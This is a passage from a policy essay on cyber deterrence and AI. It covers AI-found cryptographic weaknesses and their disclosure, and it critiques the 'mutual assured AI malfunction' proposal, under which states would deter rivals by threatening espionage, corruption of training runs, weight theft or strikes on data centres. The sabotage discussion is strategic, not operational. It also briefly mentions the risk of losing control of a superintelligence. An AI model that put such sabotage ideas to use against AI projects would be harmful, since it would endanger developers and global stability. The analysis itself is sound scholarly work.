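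If states act this way, better flaw-finding would lead to more pre-positioning in the short run, and defenders would have to get better at finding intruders as well as flaws. Anthropic's reports on Glasswing contain far less about finding intruders. Their one example is a partner bank where Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Catching a suspicious payment is easier than catching an intruder who does nothing for months, as Volt Typhoon's hackers did, because the payment gives defenders something to notice. The update also advises network owners to keep full logs and require more than a password to log in, which would help against an intruder whatever flaw had let them in.

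If AI becomes good at finding dormant intruders, it would weaken a state's ability to make threats more than faster patching does. Existing footholds would not last as long, and a target could search for them quickly after a warning.

### Secrets in private hands

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

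Under the software industry's usual practice, the finder of an ordinary flaw tells whoever maintains the software and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. But no single maintainer can fix a weakness in a mathematical method that many products share. Everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years, and publishing the details would help attackers throughout that time.

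The companies told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The statement does not mention any other government or say whether American agencies may use the weaknesses before everyone has replaced the affected systems. The question matters because the NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

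The government had already issued a public warning on 2 December, but its messages were mixed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, thought the companies' statement strongly suggested that no disaster was imminent.

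Neither company has named an affected method, but defenders can still act on the warning by switching to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Russia could do much less with the vague 2019 report of American code in its grid, because it did not know where the code was and no single replacement would have removed it. Like a patch, though, the switch has a limit. If the weaknesses affect encryption, it will not protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded.

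A government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would have preferred to stay silent, since foreign governments can make the same switch. The warning makes sense if officials expected the secret not to last long. Two companies had reached it separately within months, and their statement includes the line "American labs are not the only research labs". But officials may simply have put protecting American systems first.

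The companies gave no details, so outsiders have to take the discovery on trust. For software flaws, Anthropic eases this problem by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the full description of a flaw, before it reveals the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw when it published the hash.

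A state could in principle use hashes to make threats. Suppose it sends its rival 50 hashes, says that each was made from a description of a foothold in the rival's networks, and lets the rival choose five descriptions for it to reveal. If only half the descriptions were real, the chance that all five would be real is about 2.5 per cent. The state would lose five footholds, but the rival would have good reason to believe in most of the other 45. This would answer an objection to Neuman and Poznansky's proposal, which is that a bluffer can choose its best exploit to show.

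A state would still face the dilemma if it showed a rival hashes of descriptions of its access. The rival would begin searching at once, and the hashes prove only that the state had the access when it wrote the descriptions. The faster defenders find flaws and intruders, the sooner that proof goes out of date.

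## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. This proposal relies more heavily than any other on threats of hidden attack. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the company Scale AI.

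### What the proposal claims

"Superintelligence Strategy" warns about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. It describes the most likely route as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. A state that got there first might gain weapons nobody could resist, or it might lose control of what it had built. Its rivals would fear for their survival either way, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A government that expected sabotage would have little reason to start the project.

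According to the paper, this standoff needs no treaty, and "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". But the paper also recommends making each side's readiness to attack common knowledge. A TIME op-ed setting out the idea, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, similarly argues that the United States "must make clear" where it stands on rivals' destabilising projects.

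Some specialists doubt the premise. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the proposal as an example of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence.

### From spying to missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks as a ladder, and the secrecy-signalling dilemma affects each rung differently.

| Means | Example | If the state proves it can do this |
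|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | The rival closes the leak but cannot take back what the spies have learned |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model while it trains | The rival removes the cause and carries on from a clean copy |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power | The rival repairs the weakness before the attack |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre | The building is still there |
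| Broader hostilities | Attacking things unrelated to AI | It depends on the weapon |

Covert sabotage is the threat most weakened by disclosure. Suppose China had a way to corrupt an American *training run*, the long computation that produces an AI model, and described it to Washington as a warning. The developer would fix the weakness and lose little. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers track a model's performance closely and can return to a version saved before the damage, even if they notice it late. If the saboteur were an employee, proving that the threat was real would probably lead to that person's arrest.

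Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see an advantage for attackers in the unpredictability of AI training runs, because sabotage can pass for ordinary failure. But this also makes a failed run a poor warning, since the developers may blame their own mistakes, as Iranian scientists did when Stuxnet was breaking their centrifuges.

Stealing a model's *weights* is a partial exception, because the thief could prove the theft and still keep the copy, losing only its way in. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The paper's ladder includes this kind of theft, and a defender of the proposal, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that it counts as an attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. But proof of the theft would show the victim only that its lead was smaller than it thought, not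 that its next project would fail.

A state can reveal its missiles and still use them, so it can prove its ability to carry out a missile strike more easily than a cyberattack. But it would be less willing to carry out the strike, so a rival has more reason to doubt its resolve. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be more dangerous still. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. There is also some doubt about capability. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

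### Data centres in the Gulf

Iran both attacked and threatened data centres in 2026. On 1 March its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The damage disrupted banking and payment services in the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, observed that "the cloud" consists of buildings at physical addresses, which drones can hit.

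*Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that on 3 April an Iranian general published a video showing satellite images of Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi, with the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight". Iran lost nothing by showing what it could see, because the campus could not move. Iran's strikes in March had already shown that it was willing to attack. A ceasefire took effect within a week, so there was little time to see whether the threat would work.

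The strikes do not seem to have stopped the Gulf states from building. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, quotes the Emirati ambassador to Washington, who said in May that "we're doubling down on it". A threatened government would probably say that anyway, and Soliman found some American technology companies waiting to see how the war ended. But at least one large American investor confirmed it would go ahead with a $20 billion partnership in Qatar.

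Soliman also thinks the Gulf can defend its data centres, since only 253 of the 5,208 drones that Iran launched up to 6 May hit anything. That rate is less reassuring for a single site. If each drone has the same independent chance of hitting, a salvo of 47 has about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one through. But one drone would not destroy a campus of that size, so a good defence would still make a disabling attack much more expensive.

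The Gulf is an imperfect test of MAIM because Iran was fighting a war and wanted to hurt America's partners, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It still shows that a government can fully believe a physical threat and keep building.

### Deterring and sabotaging

Deterrence works only if the target believes the threat, while sabotage often works best if the target suspects nothing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows that states might actually damage one another's projects, or that the threat alone might lead them to avoid provocative work. A government could build a large arsenal of hidden attacks for sabotage, but the arsenal would not deter a rival that did not know about it.

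For this reason, Ee and colleagues extend their "limited change" argument to MAIM in their March 2026 report. They accept that hacking agents could attack AI companies, chip factories and power supplies, but doubt that a state could easily verify that an attacker is able to destroy its AI infrastructure on demand. They also suggest that the attacker might have better uses for its access. If Chinese hackers gained enough access to sabotage the machines made by ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, they might prefer to steal the designs.

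Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, had already answered some earlier critics by distinguishing MAIM from nuclear deterrence. They argue that MAIM requires neither retaliation nor identifying the attacker, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project has enough reason to hold back. This is correct, but the government must still expect the project to fail, and sabotage that it mistakes for bad luck gives it no reason to expect more sabotage. In the model by Vićić and colleagues, hidden attacks can make a government abandon a project because it misjudges its own chances, but that government has been deceived rather than deterred.

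Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran is a fair precedent for sabotage but a discouraging one for deterrence, since it knew from 2010 that its enrichment plant was a target and continued enriching uranium for years. They could reply that Iran never built a bomb, and that fear of attack may have kept it from trying. Even so, the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which a successful deterrent would have made unnecessary.

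### Is losing the project enough of a penalty?

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raised a different problem. A state that defies the threat loses at worst its project, which it would also lose by giving in, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose finishing a project costs *C*, success is worth *G*, and the project has a chance *p* of succeeding if nobody interferes. If sabotage has a chance *q* of stopping it, the state should continue as long as

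p(1 − q)G > C

If an AI project costs 10 and has an even chance of winning a prize of 100, the state running it should continue unless it thinks sabotage is more than 80 per cent likely to work. If the prize is worth 1,000, the threshold rises to 98 per cent. World dominance is an enormous prize, so a state pursuing it should stop only if it thinks sabotage is almost certain to work. A state that cannot show its means of attack will struggle to convince its rival of that.

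MIRI doubts that sabotage could ever be that reliable. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware may be spread over many sites and owners. In tabletop exercises that the essay describes, American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI concludes that the threat would probably need to include punishment beyond damage to the project. In the example with a prize of 100, adding a penalty of 50 whenever sabotage succeeds would lower the threshold from 80 to 40 per cent. But it would mean threatening a much wider conflict, and the target might doubt that threat too.

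The calculation omits some points in the proposal's favour. Leaders may be more cautious than an average of gains and losses implies, as MIRI accepts. They may also fear losing control of a superintelligence, which lowers the value of building one. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because warnings and small attacks could steer it away from the most dangerous methods.

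### Seeing the project in time

A rival also has to notice the project in time to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that it might not. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they can't detect a better algorithm that way, and it may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than its American competitors. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than an intelligence agency could interpret it.

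Arnold fears false alarms as well as missed warnings. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and that spies would detect a real one 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. An alarm would then have only about a 30 per cent chance of being correct. A government that attacked in response to such alarms would be wrong more often than right, and its rival might reasonably doubt that it would attack at all.

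Hendrycks argued in an earlier post, which MIRI quotes, that a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". When David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that it might take only days or weeks, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years. They also propose inspections, which would let states agree on earlier limits and so have more time to respond. MIRI considers the original version of this idea circular, because a state would need a believable threat to obtain inspections, and would need inspections to know when to carry it out.

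Hendrycks and Khoja also do not think that the limits must be exact. They point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never defined precisely what would provoke it. As with Volt Typhoon, the lack of an attack could also be because no rival has yet had a strong enough reason to try.

The speed of a recursion affects the secrecy problem too. If a recursion took six months and a rival needed three to detect it, the rival would have three months left to sabotage it, less than Sandworm needed for even its quickest known attack on Ukraine's grid. AI agents might work faster, but a careful state would want its access in place beforehand, which a missile strike does not require. The state would then have to hide that access, perhaps for years, so it could not reveal the access as a deterrent.

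### Vulnerability that needs no proof

The best defence of MAIM is that a government may fear sabotage without proof that a rival is already inside its systems, because it can see that its AI projects are easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres too large and hot to bury easily, lax security at most laboratories, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. The threat then depends on a general weakness, much as the American navy's claims in the 1980s depended on how noisy the whole Soviet submarine fleet was.

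Libicki's argument that a threat is worth no more than the cost of escaping it also supports the proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and that such a project could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A threat that expensive to escape could be worth far more than one against exposed water pumps. But the estimate is for protection from missiles. Protecting a laboratory's networks would presumably cost much less, so a threat to hack them would be worth less too.

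Knowing that a project is open to attack also does not mean knowing that an attack would stop it. Hackers might easily get into a laboratory and still delay its work by only a few weeks. Pointing to general vulnerability therefore answers the objection that a state cannot reveal its access, but only partly answers the argument made by Ee and colleagues.

The defence also assumes that the weakness will last. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. This is close to a promise to stay open to attack, which Gartzke and Lindsay thought no target could credibly make. Such a promise might be credible for buildings, because satellites could spot a huge underground site under construction. But nobody outside a laboratory can easily check whether it has repaired its software. Laboratories have other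 reasons to make those repairs, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want dangerous models kept away from terrorists. It would be difficult for a laboratory to keep terrorists out while remaining open to a superpower's hackers.

Other RAND work recommends the opposite course. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening the industry, along with mutual promises not to attack. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being able to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja see some benefit even if a rival hardens its projects, because the expense would leave the rival less to spend on research.

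If both countries followed RAND's advice, the threat of hacking would probably weaken first, because repairing software takes less time than burying a data centre. Deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.
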